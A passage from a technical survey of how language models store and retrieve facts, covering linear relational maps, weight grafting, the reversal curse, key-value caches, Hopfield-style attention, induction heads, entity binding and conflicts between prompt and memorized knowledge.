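Δ*s* = *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*)

The researchers computed this change with an approximate inverse. For several relations, adding it switched the model's answer about as reliably as inserting the other subject's actual vector.

The maps can find the true answer even when the model doesn't give it. Hernandez and colleagues repeated a falsehood in the prompt, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then had GPT-J complete the same sentence. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2 percent of the time. The map for the relation, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54 percent of cases and in the top three in 71 percent. GPT-J had added information about London to its representation of "England", but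 later steps favored the repeated answer.

For other relations, no linear map worked. GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies, but the best map matched its answers less than 6 percent of the time. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar range in OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5 percent for a country's capital to 7.5 percent for a person's father.

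They traced much of this variation to the subject's vector. Using only the neutral prompt "… is known for", they built a readout for each type of subject, such as countries or people, and measured how highly it ranked the model's answers. Although the readout had no information about the relation, its scores predicted how well the linear maps worked for 28 relations, with a rank correlation of 0.74. For example, a country's vector makes its capital prominent, while most people's vectors contain little information about their fathers.

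The number of possible answers matters too. A map for the gender of a first name has only two, so it can do well even though the readout ranks them low. Scoring only the first token can also make a map look better than it is. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer for the university they attended began with "University", so a map that always returned that word would match the model 59 percent of the time.

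If a subject's vector doesn't make the answer prominent and the model still answers correctly, later layers must do more than simply read it out. They might decode a faint trace of the answer in several steps, or hold the fact in their own weights.

### Swapping weights instead of activations

Researchers have trouble telling from activation patching whether a layer retrieves a fact or only passes it on. Suppose layer 12 adds the answer to the vector at the last token and layers 13 to 20 pass it on unchanged. Copying the vector after layer 20 into another run also copies the answer, although layer 20 had no part in retrieving it. Overwriting the vector also deletes everything that earlier layers wrote to it, including information that a later layer may need for its own lookup. Causal tracing has the same problem, because restoring a vector restores everything that earlier layers wrote to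 it.

Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, therefore swapped weights and left the activations alone. They took a pretrained model and fine-tuned a copy on new facts, which gave them two versions that differ mainly in whether they contain those facts. Their method, dynamic weight grafting, processes a prompt one token at a time and chooses for each token which version's weights to use:

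*w*_c(*t*) = *w*_c from the pretrained model if γ_c(*t*) = 0
*w*_c(*t*) = *w*_c from the fine-tuned model if γ_c(*t*) = 1

Here *c* is a component, such as the MLP in layer 5, *t* is the token's position, and γ is a list of switches that the researchers set in advance. The model stores the attention keys and values it computes at each token, so it can use them at later tokens even if it processes those tokens with the other version's weights. If a swap produces the right answer, the new weights must have contributed something at the swapped positions that the old weights lacked.

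The new facts were about invented films with real actors. Each of the 1,000 films was described in about ten wordings, some like news articles and others like questions and answers. The researchers fine-tuned four models with between 1.2 and 2.8 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They then tested prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted an answer as correct if the co-star's first token was among the model's top five predictions.

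### Two pathways

If enrichment were the only way to recall a fact, new weights at the actor's name should be enough, because the pretrained model already has heads that extract attributes. New weights at the last token alone should do nothing, since the name's vector would contain no trace of the film. The results were different:

| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Correct answer in the top five |
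|---|---|
| Actor's name only (enrichment) | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| Last token only (recall) | 53% in Gemma |
| Actor's name and last token | Close to the fully fine-tuned model in all four |
| Everything except the name and last token | Near zero in all four |

The fully fine-tuned Gemma scored 100 percent. Each pathway can therefore supply some facts without the other, but many facts need both, and at least one pathway is necessary. The facts that need both would fit the additive account if each pathway alone raises the right answer too little to put it in the top five.

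The recall pathway was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. This may be one reason earlier studies, which mostly used GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, emphasized enrichment. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia, tokens between the name and the end of the prompt also seem to help, perhaps by reading the enriched name and passing the answer on.

In the film prompt, the last token is also the relation's preposition, so the result might have depended on that word. The researchers repeated the test with a question whose answer begins "An actor named", and the last token was just as important.

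Next, they looked for the components behind the recall pathway. Training a model on "Tom Cruise stars with Josh Hartnett" does not teach it to answer who Hartnett stars with. So they trained one model that learned the task's format but not the facts in the direction tested, and another that learned the facts in both directions. They then swapped parts of the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, swapping the MLPs and *W*_O, the matrix through which attention heads write their output, worked nearly as well as swapping the MLPs and all of attention. Swapping the MLPs without *W*_O lowered accuracy by 29 percent in Gemma and 41 percent in Llama.

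The 2026 version of the study, *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, places the retrieval step in the MLPs of the final layers. Attention still has to carry the actor's identity from the name to the last token, which requires attention weights trained on the task at both positions. This helps explain why Geva and colleagues found attention more important than MLPs for extraction. Blocking attention also removes the input that the late MLPs need, so this test can't show whether attention or the MLPs hold the fact.

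In all these experiments, the models learned the facts in fine-tuning, from many repetitions of similar sentences. Each pathway was weaker by itself when the fine-tuning was gentler and mixed in other text, and also when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 films released after the model. In the film experiment, using the new weights at both the name and the last token still recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

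Pretraining may distribute facts differently, because they appear in far more varied sentences. But if it also stores some facts in the late MLPs, Merullo and colleagues could have erased some facts when they edited MLPs in later layers, as well as disrupting the retrieval of others.

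## Several routes to one fact, and why wording matters

In the experiments with invented films, fine-tuned models could recall some facts either at the actor's name or at the last token of the prompt. So a fact need not be tied to a single place in a network, and there may be several ways to retrieve it even at the name's position. Models also often fail to give a fact when the question's format or direction changes, which is hard to explain if they use the same stored information to answer every question.

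### Layers that a fact can't skip

To find the layers that a model needs at the subject's position, Hochman and colleagues patched activations from the Bill Gates prompt into the Merkel prompt. If the model then answers "English", the information about Merkel did not reach the output.

Their search starts from the earliest layer at which they can freeze Merkel's vector and still get "German", which is layer 9 in the paper's illustration. They then try to skip layers below it by putting Merkel's embedding directly into a higher layer. The skipped layers get the activations from the Gates prompt, so later tokens that read from those layers get only information about Gates. Layer 4 is the highest layer the embedding can jump to with the model still answering "German", so it belongs to the path. A jump to layer 5 makes the model answer "English". The search continues from layer 4's output, which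 can jump as far as layer 8, and stops when freezing the newest output is enough for the right answer.

They ran this on 2,000 prompts per model from CounterFact, a dataset by Meng and colleagues, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. The average path had 5.91 steps in Llama 3.1 8B and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B, counting the embedding as a step, so a single layer is rarely enough. The paper's title also calls the process "non-contiguous", which fits Qwen better than Llama. About 79 percent of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer, but only 33 percent of Llama's did. On average, Llama's paths skipped less than one layer before their end point.

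To look for other routes, the researchers continued the search to the model's last layer. They found a second path for 82.7 percent of facts in Qwen and 80.1 percent in Llama. These paths were longer, with 9.47 and 10.47 steps, and ended around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the prompts, the early steps of one path also worked with the late steps of the other, so some facts have more than two routes.

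The depth of the alternatives depends partly on the method, because the search always takes the longest jump that works. When the researchers fed skipped layers the latest vector on the path instead of Gates's activations, Llama's alternatives ended around layer 18, but the number of steps hardly changed. Whether an undisturbed model ever uses the alternatives remains unclear.

### Self-repair

Models can also compensate for damage during a run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer during factual recall made another attention layer contribute more to the answer. The second layer changes its output in response to the damage, so this is more than redundancy between two components that always work side by side.

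*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for single heads in Pythia 1B on a million tokens of text. Let Δ*logit* be the total change in a token's logit when researchers ablate a head, and Δ*direct* the change in what that head itself adds to the logit. Then

self-repair = Δ*logit* − Δ*direct*

Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit for "German", but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3. Self-repair is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7, so the rest of the model has replaced 70 percent of the head's contribution. Ablating a head that normally contributes a lot can therefore cause only a small drop. Many heads in Pythia's later layers showed self-repair, although it was never complete.

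It is unclear why models do this. *The Hydra Effect* points out that they never face this kind of ablation in normal use, so the ability looks like a waste of parameters.

### The same fact in six formats

Several routes to a fact would make recall more reliable if every question could use all of them. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether a model that answers correctly about a fact in one format also does so in others. They followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The formats were a sentence to continue, a blank to fill, an open question, a multiple-choice question, a choice of the *wrong* answer, and a statement to judge true or false.

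A fact counted as known in a format once the model's average probability for the right answer, adjusted for guessing, was above 0.6. If all formats draw on one store, a fact known in one of them should be available in any other that the model can handle. Writing *E* for the checkpoint at which something first appears, this predicts

*E*(fact, format) ≤ max(*E*(fact, any other format), *E*(format))

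where *E*(format) is the first checkpoint at which the model knows a quarter of the facts in that format. For example, if the model can fill in "Paris" at checkpoint 20 and can handle open questions from checkpoint 30, it should answer an open question about France's capital by checkpoint 30. In 47.9 percent of the 1,031 cases that could test the prediction, the fact had not appeared by then. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3 percent.

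A simpler explanation for part of this is that recognizing "Paris" among four options takes less knowledge than producing it. When a model first knew a fact in one of the three formats that only require choosing or judging an answer, the fact appeared on time in only 3 to 42 percent of cases, leaving aside the true-or-false format. For facts that the model could first produce, the range was 40 to 90 percent. Weakly stored facts in a single store could cause this difference. But weak storage explains less well why even facts that the model could already produce often failed to appear on time.

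### Separate neurons for separate formats

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the neurons and attention heads that support each combination of fact and format, using OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models. For each combination they trained a mask, a list of on-off switches with one for every neuron and head. The components that the mask selects for an open question about France's capital should pass three tests:

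- *Necessity.* When the researchers set the selected components to zero, the model should stop answering "Paris".
- *Sufficiency.* The researchers replace "France" in the prompt with placeholder letters, then copy in the selected components' activations from the intact prompt. The model should answer "Paris" again.
- *Specificity.* Neither change should affect France's capital in other formats, or other capitals in the same format.

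A further penalty keeps the number of selected components small. For countries' official languages in OLMo 2 7B, setting these components to zero lowered accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format, and elsewhere by at most 8 percent. Copying in their activations restored 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost to the placeholders. Setting the components to zero did less damage when models could reason before answering.

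At first, the researchers did not let masks for the same fact overlap. When they dropped this rule, two formats still shared only about 5 percent of the neurons selected for either. Random selections from the same layers would share 0.4 percent, so the formats may have a small core of neurons in common.

The masks might find such sets too easily. These models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the number of possible selections is enormous, and the training rewards the same separation that the researchers report. They respond that they evaluated the masks on wordings and other facts that the training had not used. This rules out flukes of particular sentences, but it doesn't show that the model keeps a separate copy of the fact for each format. If the formats also shared some important neurons, the specificity penalty would steer the masks away from those neurons, because ablating them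 would harm the other formats. That could be why some masks lowered accuracy by only 29 percent.

A good control would exclude the components that a mask selected and search again for the same fact in the same format. Elhelo and colleagues suggest this but leave it for future work. The search might well succeed, given how often Hochman and colleagues found a second path. If it did, format would be only one of many ways to divide the neurons that support a fact.

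### The reversal curse

A model may be able to retrieve some facts in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts with the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 wordings. Given the description, the model named the right person 96.7 percent of the time. Given the name, it produced the right description 0.1 percent of the time. When they trained it on facts with the name first and then gave it a description, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

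Models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the problem lies in what training stores. The problem also seems to affect real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the child when given the parent only 33 percent of the time. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that the reverse question has to use the inverse relation. If Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the reverse question has to ask for her son, not her mother.

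An associative memory has the same asymmetry. For a stored pair *vk*ᵀ, with a key of length 1,

(*vk*ᵀ)*k* = *v*, but (*vk*ᵀ)*v* = (*k* · *v*)*v*

If the key and value are nearly at right angles, the second result is close to zero, and it never points toward *k*. Retrieving the key from the value requires another entry, *kv*ᵀ. Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation for language models. Training on "A is B" may change the representation of A so that it contains B, but lowering the loss at B does not require storing A with B.

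In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer trained only on forward facts scores all candidate answers to a reverse question equally. They got around this by adding sentences that carry no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data.

A simplified case with one couple shows why this can work. Take a matrix with a column for each name in the question and a row for each answer, Alice first and Bob second. The fact that Alice's husband is Bob requires a positive number at the lower left, and the added sentences require positive numbers on the diagonal. If these are all 1, the rows are

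(1, *q*) and (1, 1)

where *q* links Bob back to Alice. When gradient descent trains a matrix as a product of two others, it tends to keep the sum of the singular values small, which favors matrices with few independent directions. This sum is 2.24 for *q* = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at *q* = 1, where the rows are equal. Training therefore fills in the reverse link. Bob's column now supports both names equally, and the word "wife" tips the balance toward Alice. Without the added sentences, the sum is smallest with *q* at zero.

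Ma and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.2 1B with 100 randomly paired couples. The model answered about 50 percent of the reverse questions correctly, up from almost none. But the simple sentence about Alice's name didn't work, so they had to use "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which already makes "Alice" the answer to a question about a wife. Accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent for one-token names to 10 percent for three-token names.

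Other remedies also train the model to predict the entity that came first. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forward and reversed, keeping names intact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid parts of sentences and trained models to restore them. On the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*, this raised reverse accuracy to 86 percent in BERT and 45 percent in Gemma 3 4B. When they never hid the first entity, accuracy fell to zero.

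The models that succeeded still seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the MLP activations for each at the point where the model gives the answer, and found them far apart. However, the model names a different entity in each case, so the activations could differ even if both questions drew on a single stored fact.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failures to the order of the training text rather than to trouble understanding inverse relations. Training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. This may be why the gap is much smaller for well-documented facts in recent models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded when asked directly and 74 percent when asked in reverse. When the model reasoned before answering, the gap narrowed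 from 9 points to 2.

In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But multiple choice lets a model answer with the forward association alone, without a reverse entry. If a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and lists Oasis as an option, the layers at "Oasis" can add the club to the name's vector, and later layers only have to match it with the question.

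### Memorized but not extractable

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect from rephrasing a question without changing its direction. But many of the Wikipedia facts they tested probably appear in several forms in the training data. Facts that a model has seen in only one form are harder for it to use.

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies of 100,000 invented people to show that varied wording and sentence order help a model answer questions about what it has learned. They trained a GPT-2-style model on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on the other half. When each person had one biography, with the attributes always in the same order, the model could complete the biographies almost perfectly but answered 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order,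 it answered 96.6 percent correctly. When only the wording differed, it answered 41 percent correctly.

In one biography, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked at Meta. A model can predict "Meta" from the earlier details without linking it to her name, and probes showed that this was the problem with training on one biography per person. A probe could identify the employer in only about 2 percent of cases until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. When the model was trained on varied biographies, the probe was nearly 100 percent accurate before any attribute had appeared.

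In effect, the first model had stored the employer under the wrong key. A question supplies only the name, so the model couldn't retrieve the answer, even after extensive fine-tuning. The birth date was a partial exception, at 33 percent, because it always came directly after the name. To avoid this failure, Zucchet and colleagues varied the sentences in the biographies they used.

Adding questions about half of the people to the original training also helped. Accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6 percent, even with only one biography per person. Including varied biographies for some people improved answers about the rest, so a model can apparently learn from them how to attach attributes to names in general.

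### How the parts change roles during training

The route to a fact can also change after a model has learned it. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced 160 facts through 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B and the finished model. They worked backward from each output token, kept the attention heads and MLP layers that contributed most, and sorted them by how specialized they were. Some contributed throughout the sentence, while others contributed mainly to names and answers, to the answers for one relation, or to the answer for a single fact.

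The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Most of the early ones had general roles, and specialized heads appeared later. The number of heads specific to single facts grew from 11 to 99, and this group changed the most. Of all the heads with this role in either the last snapshot or the finished model, only about 20 percent had it in both. But the last snapshot was from step 200,000 of about 650,000, so more than two-thirds of training came after it. The method also uses a fixed threshold, so a head close to it can change roles after a tiny change in its contribution.

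MLP layers looked much more stable and mostly kept general roles. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this apparent stability may come from treating each MLP layer as a single unit and using a higher threshold for MLPs than for heads. A fact could move among the thousands of neurons in a layer without this analysis detecting it.

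## Looking things up in the prompt

The facts discussed so far are stored in the weights. If the prompt includes the statement that Merkel grew up speaking Danish, the answer can also come from a second store, the activations the network keeps for tokens it has already processed. Attention heads retrieve information from this store.

### Attention as a soft lookup

An attention head compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k*ⱼ of every token so far, and returns a mix of their values *v*ⱼ, weighted by how well the keys match:

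*A*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₗ exp(*q* · *k*ₗ/√*d*)

*o* = Σⱼ *A*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

where *d* is the number of dimensions in the query. Suppose that three tokens have scores of 4, 1 and 0 after the division by √*d*. Their shares are then 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 percent, so the head returns mostly the first value. If the query were twice as long, the scores would double and the first share would rise to 99.7 percent. If all the scores were equal, the head would return the plain average.

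Without the softmax, the head would return Σⱼ (*q* · *k*ⱼ)*v*ⱼ, which is the query multiplied by the matrix Σⱼ *v*ⱼ*k*ⱼᵀ. This is the linear associative memory again, and the network could add each new key-value pair to the matrix and then discard the pair. The softmax uses each match score separately, so the network has to keep every key and value.

Some recent models use both designs. *Minima-KV* (2026) describes Qwen3.6-27B, in which 16 of the 64 layers keep keys and values for every token. The other 48 store information from the tokens in a fixed-size memory.

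### The key-value cache

Later tokens can't change what the network computed at earlier ones, so the network computes each token's keys and values once and stores them in a key-value cache. Writing to the cache takes a single pass, whereas training needs many exposures to put a fact into the weights. Each token has its own entry, so deleting one leaves the others intact, although later entries may already contain information that attention copied from the deleted one.

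The cache normally disappears when the conversation ends. Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, propose that personal assistants instead save the cache of every conversation and reload it when a question comes up. If the model and the token positions are the same, reloading gives the same result as rereading the text, apart from rounding errors. A different model can't use the saved cache, so the assistant would save the text as well.

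The cache takes up a lot of space. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size per token as

2 × layers × key-value heads × dimensions per head × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 layers, and each layer's 32 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values. With 128 dimensions per head and 2 bytes per number, Llama 3.1 8B needs

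2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

or about a million bits. At around 122,000 tokens, the cache is as large as the model's weights. An assistant that reads 30,000 tokens a day would fill about 1.4 terabytes a year, while the text itself would take up only 49 megabytes by Kfir and Kfir's estimate.

Weights store facts far more compactly than a prompt's cache does. At 2 bits per parameter, one of the 48-bit biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used needs about 24 parameters, or 48 bytes. If the same biography takes up 60 tokens in a prompt, its cache entries fill 7.9 megabytes, over 160,000 times as much.

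The cache doesn't contain much more information than the text, since the network can recompute the whole cache from it. Much of the space holds the results of processing. For example, the entries for "Merkel" can include attributes that the MLPs added, so a lookup in the prompt can also return a fact that came from the weights.

### One step of a modern Hopfield network

Classical Hopfield networks hold only about 0.138 patterns per neuron. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced a version with a much higher capacity and showed that its update is the attention formula. Let *x*ᵢ be the stored patterns, ξ the network's current state, and β a constant that sets how sharply it chooses. The energy is

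*E* = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β *x*ᵢ · ξ) + ½ ξ · ξ + constant

Its gradient is ξ − Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where the shares *p* are the softmax of the scores β *x*ᵢ · ξ. Subtracting the gradient from ξ gives the new state:

ξ_new = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

An attention head computes these same shares when ξ is the query, the patterns are the keys and β = 1/√*d*. The head then uses the shares to mix values instead of keys, and it performs only one update, whereas a Hopfield network can repeat the update until it settles. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update is enough when the patterns are well separated.

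The capacity is high because the softmax suppresses wrong patterns exponentially. If the right pattern's dot product with the query is at least Δ larger than any other's, each wrong pattern gets a share of at most *e*^(−βΔ). All *N* − 1 wrong patterns together get at most

(*N* − 1)*e*^(−βΔ)

With βΔ = 10 and a thousand patterns, this is less than 5 percent. For random patterns whose squared length grows in proportion to *d*, Δ also grows with *d*, so the number of patterns can grow exponentially in *d*.

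"Exponential" doesn't always mean large, though. The theorem guarantees at least

*N* = √*p* *c*^((*d*−1)/4)

patterns, where *p* is now the accepted probability of failure and *c* depends mainly on β and the length of the patterns. In one of the paper's examples, *d* is 75, *p* is 0.001 and *c* is 1.37, which guarantees only about 11 patterns. Raising *d* to 128 gives about 460. That example also sets β to 1. With the 1/√*d* that transformers use, the patterns would have to be about 3.4 times as long for the same guarantee at 128 dimensions.

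The theorem also assumes random patterns of equal length and a query already close to the pattern it should retrieve. A transformer's keys aren't random, and tokens with similar meanings may have similar keys. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) points out that these networks retrieve patterns only approximately and can settle on a blend of several.

This capacity doesn't conflict with the limits on matrix memories, because the network stores every pattern in full. By the formula that Barnfield and colleagues proved, a 128-by-128 matrix can hold roughly 1,160 pairs in its 16,384 numbers. An attention head with 128 dimensions stores 256 numbers per token, so it needs about 297,000 numbers, 18 times as many, to hold the same number of pairs.

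### Induction heads

The simplest use of this store is to repeat something from earlier in the text. Suppose that a model splits "Merkel" into "Mer" and "kel", and the name has already appeared once. When "Mer" appears again, "kel" is a good prediction. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers make it:

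1. At every token, the earlier head copies in information about the token just before it. The vector at "kel" now also indicates that "Mer" came before.
2. At the second "Mer", the later head computes a query that matches keys indicating "Mer came before". It therefore attends to "kel" and raises that token's logit.

The later head is called an induction head. The circuit needs two layers because the induction head's keys must already contain what the first head copied. The circuit doesn't depend on specific tokens, so it also works for pairs that never appeared in training. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated random sequences.

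"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using the text it has already read. The paper measures this ability as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token. In models with more than one layer, most of it appeared during a short period early in training, just as the induction heads formed. Changing the architecture to shift when the heads could form also shifted when in-context learning improved. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

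*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds evidence from somewhat larger models on artificial sequences. Switching off all the induction heads reduced the accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. This confirms that the heads matter for repeating patterns, but is weaker evidence about other kinds of in-context learning.

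An induction head that matches only one token is often not enough. A text may mention both San Francisco and San Diego, so "San" alone doesn't determine what comes next.

### Keeping Ann's key apart from Bob's map

The same problem arises with "Ann has the key. Bob has the map. Bob has the". Matching on "the" finds "key" and "map" equally well, so the network also has to represent which object belongs to whom, a task known as binding.

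Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add matching tags to the vectors of things that belong together. In this example, the vectors would be

Ann + *b*₁, key + *c*₁, Bob + *b*₂, map + *c*₂

To answer a question about Bob, the network retrieves the object whose tag matches his. The researchers tested this in LLaMA 30B with texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They averaged over 500 samples to estimate the difference between the first and second tags, then used it to swap them:

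| Change to the activations | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tags on the countries swapped | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Tags on the people swapped | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both swapped | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model give each person the other's city. Swapping both sets restored the right pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

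The tags also work across tasks. In a version with three people, replacing the tags with tags from a task about fruits gave 0.80 accuracy, compared with 0.88 for the task's own tags and 0.33 for guessing. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) then linked binding to a part of the activations that encodes the order in which things are mentioned.

Order works well for two or three pairs but not for long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found three ways of retrieving an answer:

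- *Positional*: find the answer in the second group, because the question is about the second group.
- *Lexical*: find the answer in the group that contains "Bob".
- *Reflexive*: follow a direct pointer to the answer's own token.

The pointer helps with questions such as "Who has the map?" "Bob" comes before "map", so the vector at "Bob" can't contain anything about the map. But the network can form a pointer to "Bob" when it reads "map" and use it later to find the name.

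To tell the three kinds of lookup apart, the researchers patched the last token's vector from one prompt into another. The receiving prompt said that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. In the source prompt, Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about her. After the patch, a positional lookup should return "jam", a lexical one "ale" and a reflexive one "pie".

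Position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, and many errors were items from neighboring groups. The models relied more on the lexical and reflexive lookups there.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the score of group *i*:

score = *w*_pos × (bell curve centered on the positional match) + *w*_lex (if *i* is the lexical match) + *w*_ref (if *i* is the reflexive match)

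The bell curve is wider in the middle of the list, where position is less precise. For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's output probabilities, where 1 is identical. Predictions from position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. The researchers averaged the model's outputs over many prompts before fitting the formula, so the formula may predict single answers less well.

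When they inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical lookup weakened and the positional one became less precise for early groups. They suggest this may be why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### When the prompt contradicts the weights

If the prompt says that Merkel grew up speaking Danish, the prompt and the model's weights support different answers. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement, such as that Poland's capital is London, and then asked about the same fact. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across six kinds of fact. This is partly because small models know less. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so they had no memorized answer to give for those questions.

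How well a model knows a fact also affects whether it follows the prompt. For frequently mentioned countries, 17 of the 31 models were more likely to answer with the memorized capital, though Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) similarly found that a Llama model followed the prompt 84.6 percent of the time for the facts it was least certain of, and 53.8 percent for those it was most certain of.

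But wording can outweigh all of this. When a false statement about a capital was followed by a plain question, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized answer. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, the model gave the memorized answer 95 percent of the time. Stating the falsehood twice made every Pythia model follow the prompt in 85 to 97 percent of cases. So a result from one wording is weak evidence of how much a model relies on its prompt in general.

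Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, looked for the activations behind such a choice. They told models either that grass is "definitely purple" or that there is "an unverified rumor" that it is purple. Qwen2.5-7B followed the confident claims 90 percent of the time and the rumors 14 percent. Using other prompts, in which the claim was true, the researchers found the direction *s* in which the activations for the two wordings differed. They then gave each rumor prompt the confident prompt's value along that direction:

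*h*′ = *h* + (*z*_confident − *z*_rumor)*s*

Here *h* is the activation for the rumor prompt and *z* is a prompt's value along *s*. They also made the opposite swap, and repeated both swaps in eight layers. They report that this closed 68 percent of the gap in Qwen, 56 percent in Llama and 30 percent in OLMo, while swaps along random directions did almost nothing. But each figure is the sum of the two swaps' effects, so a perfect exchange would score 200 percent. On average, one swap moved Qwen about a third of the way from one behavior to the other. The direction therefore contributes to the choice, but most of the effect must come from elsewhere in the activations.

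Another test used facts about countries and US states. A direction learned from one set of facts identified confident wording in the other almost perfectly, but changing the activations along that direction in any single layer shifted the choice by less than 4 percentage points.

### Learning to use stored facts

A model often has to combine information in the prompt with information stored in its weights. Suppose it has to continue the list "Jack, Boston, Alice, New York, Bob". If Jack was born in Boston and Alice in New York, the answer is Bob's birthplace. The prompt shows which relation is meant, but Bob's birthplace has to come from the weights.

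In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) analyzed how fine-tuning teaches this. They built a one-layer transformer whose MLP already stored the fact triples and returned the third part of a triple when given the other two. They trained only the attention. The model had to output the relation, then the answer.

The difficulty is that Jack may have worked in New York and Alice in Boston. Let *v*₁ to *v*₄ be the attention shares of "Jack", "Boston", "Alice" and "New York". Attention adds up the four vectors, so the MLP has to work out from the shares which person goes with which city. Apart from terms that are the same for both relations, their scores are proportional to

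born in: *v*₁*v*₂ + *v*₃*v*₄
worked in: *v*₁*v*₄ + *v*₂*v*₃

If all four shares are 0.25, both relations score 0.125 and the model can't distinguish them. With shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, "born in" scores 0.17 and "worked in" scores 0.08. The model therefore has to give equal attention to the two members of each pair, but more attention to one pair than the other.

Huang and colleagues proved that training produces this pattern. In the simplest case, training first settles on equal attention to all four tokens, until a small random change to the attention weights breaks the tie. The number of training examples needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts, and in experiments, eight sequences were often enough. Similar attention patterns appeared when they trained the MLP instead of constructing it.

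A few examples are enough because fine-tuning only has to teach the model to combine keys that the MLP already recognizes. Fine-tuning couldn't teach Allen-Zhu and Li's model to retrieve facts it had stored under the wrong keys.

The result also depends on showing the model the relation as an intermediate step during training. Huang and colleagues proved that the same one-layer model can't get more than a third of the answers right without that step.

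## Combining facts and computing in parallel

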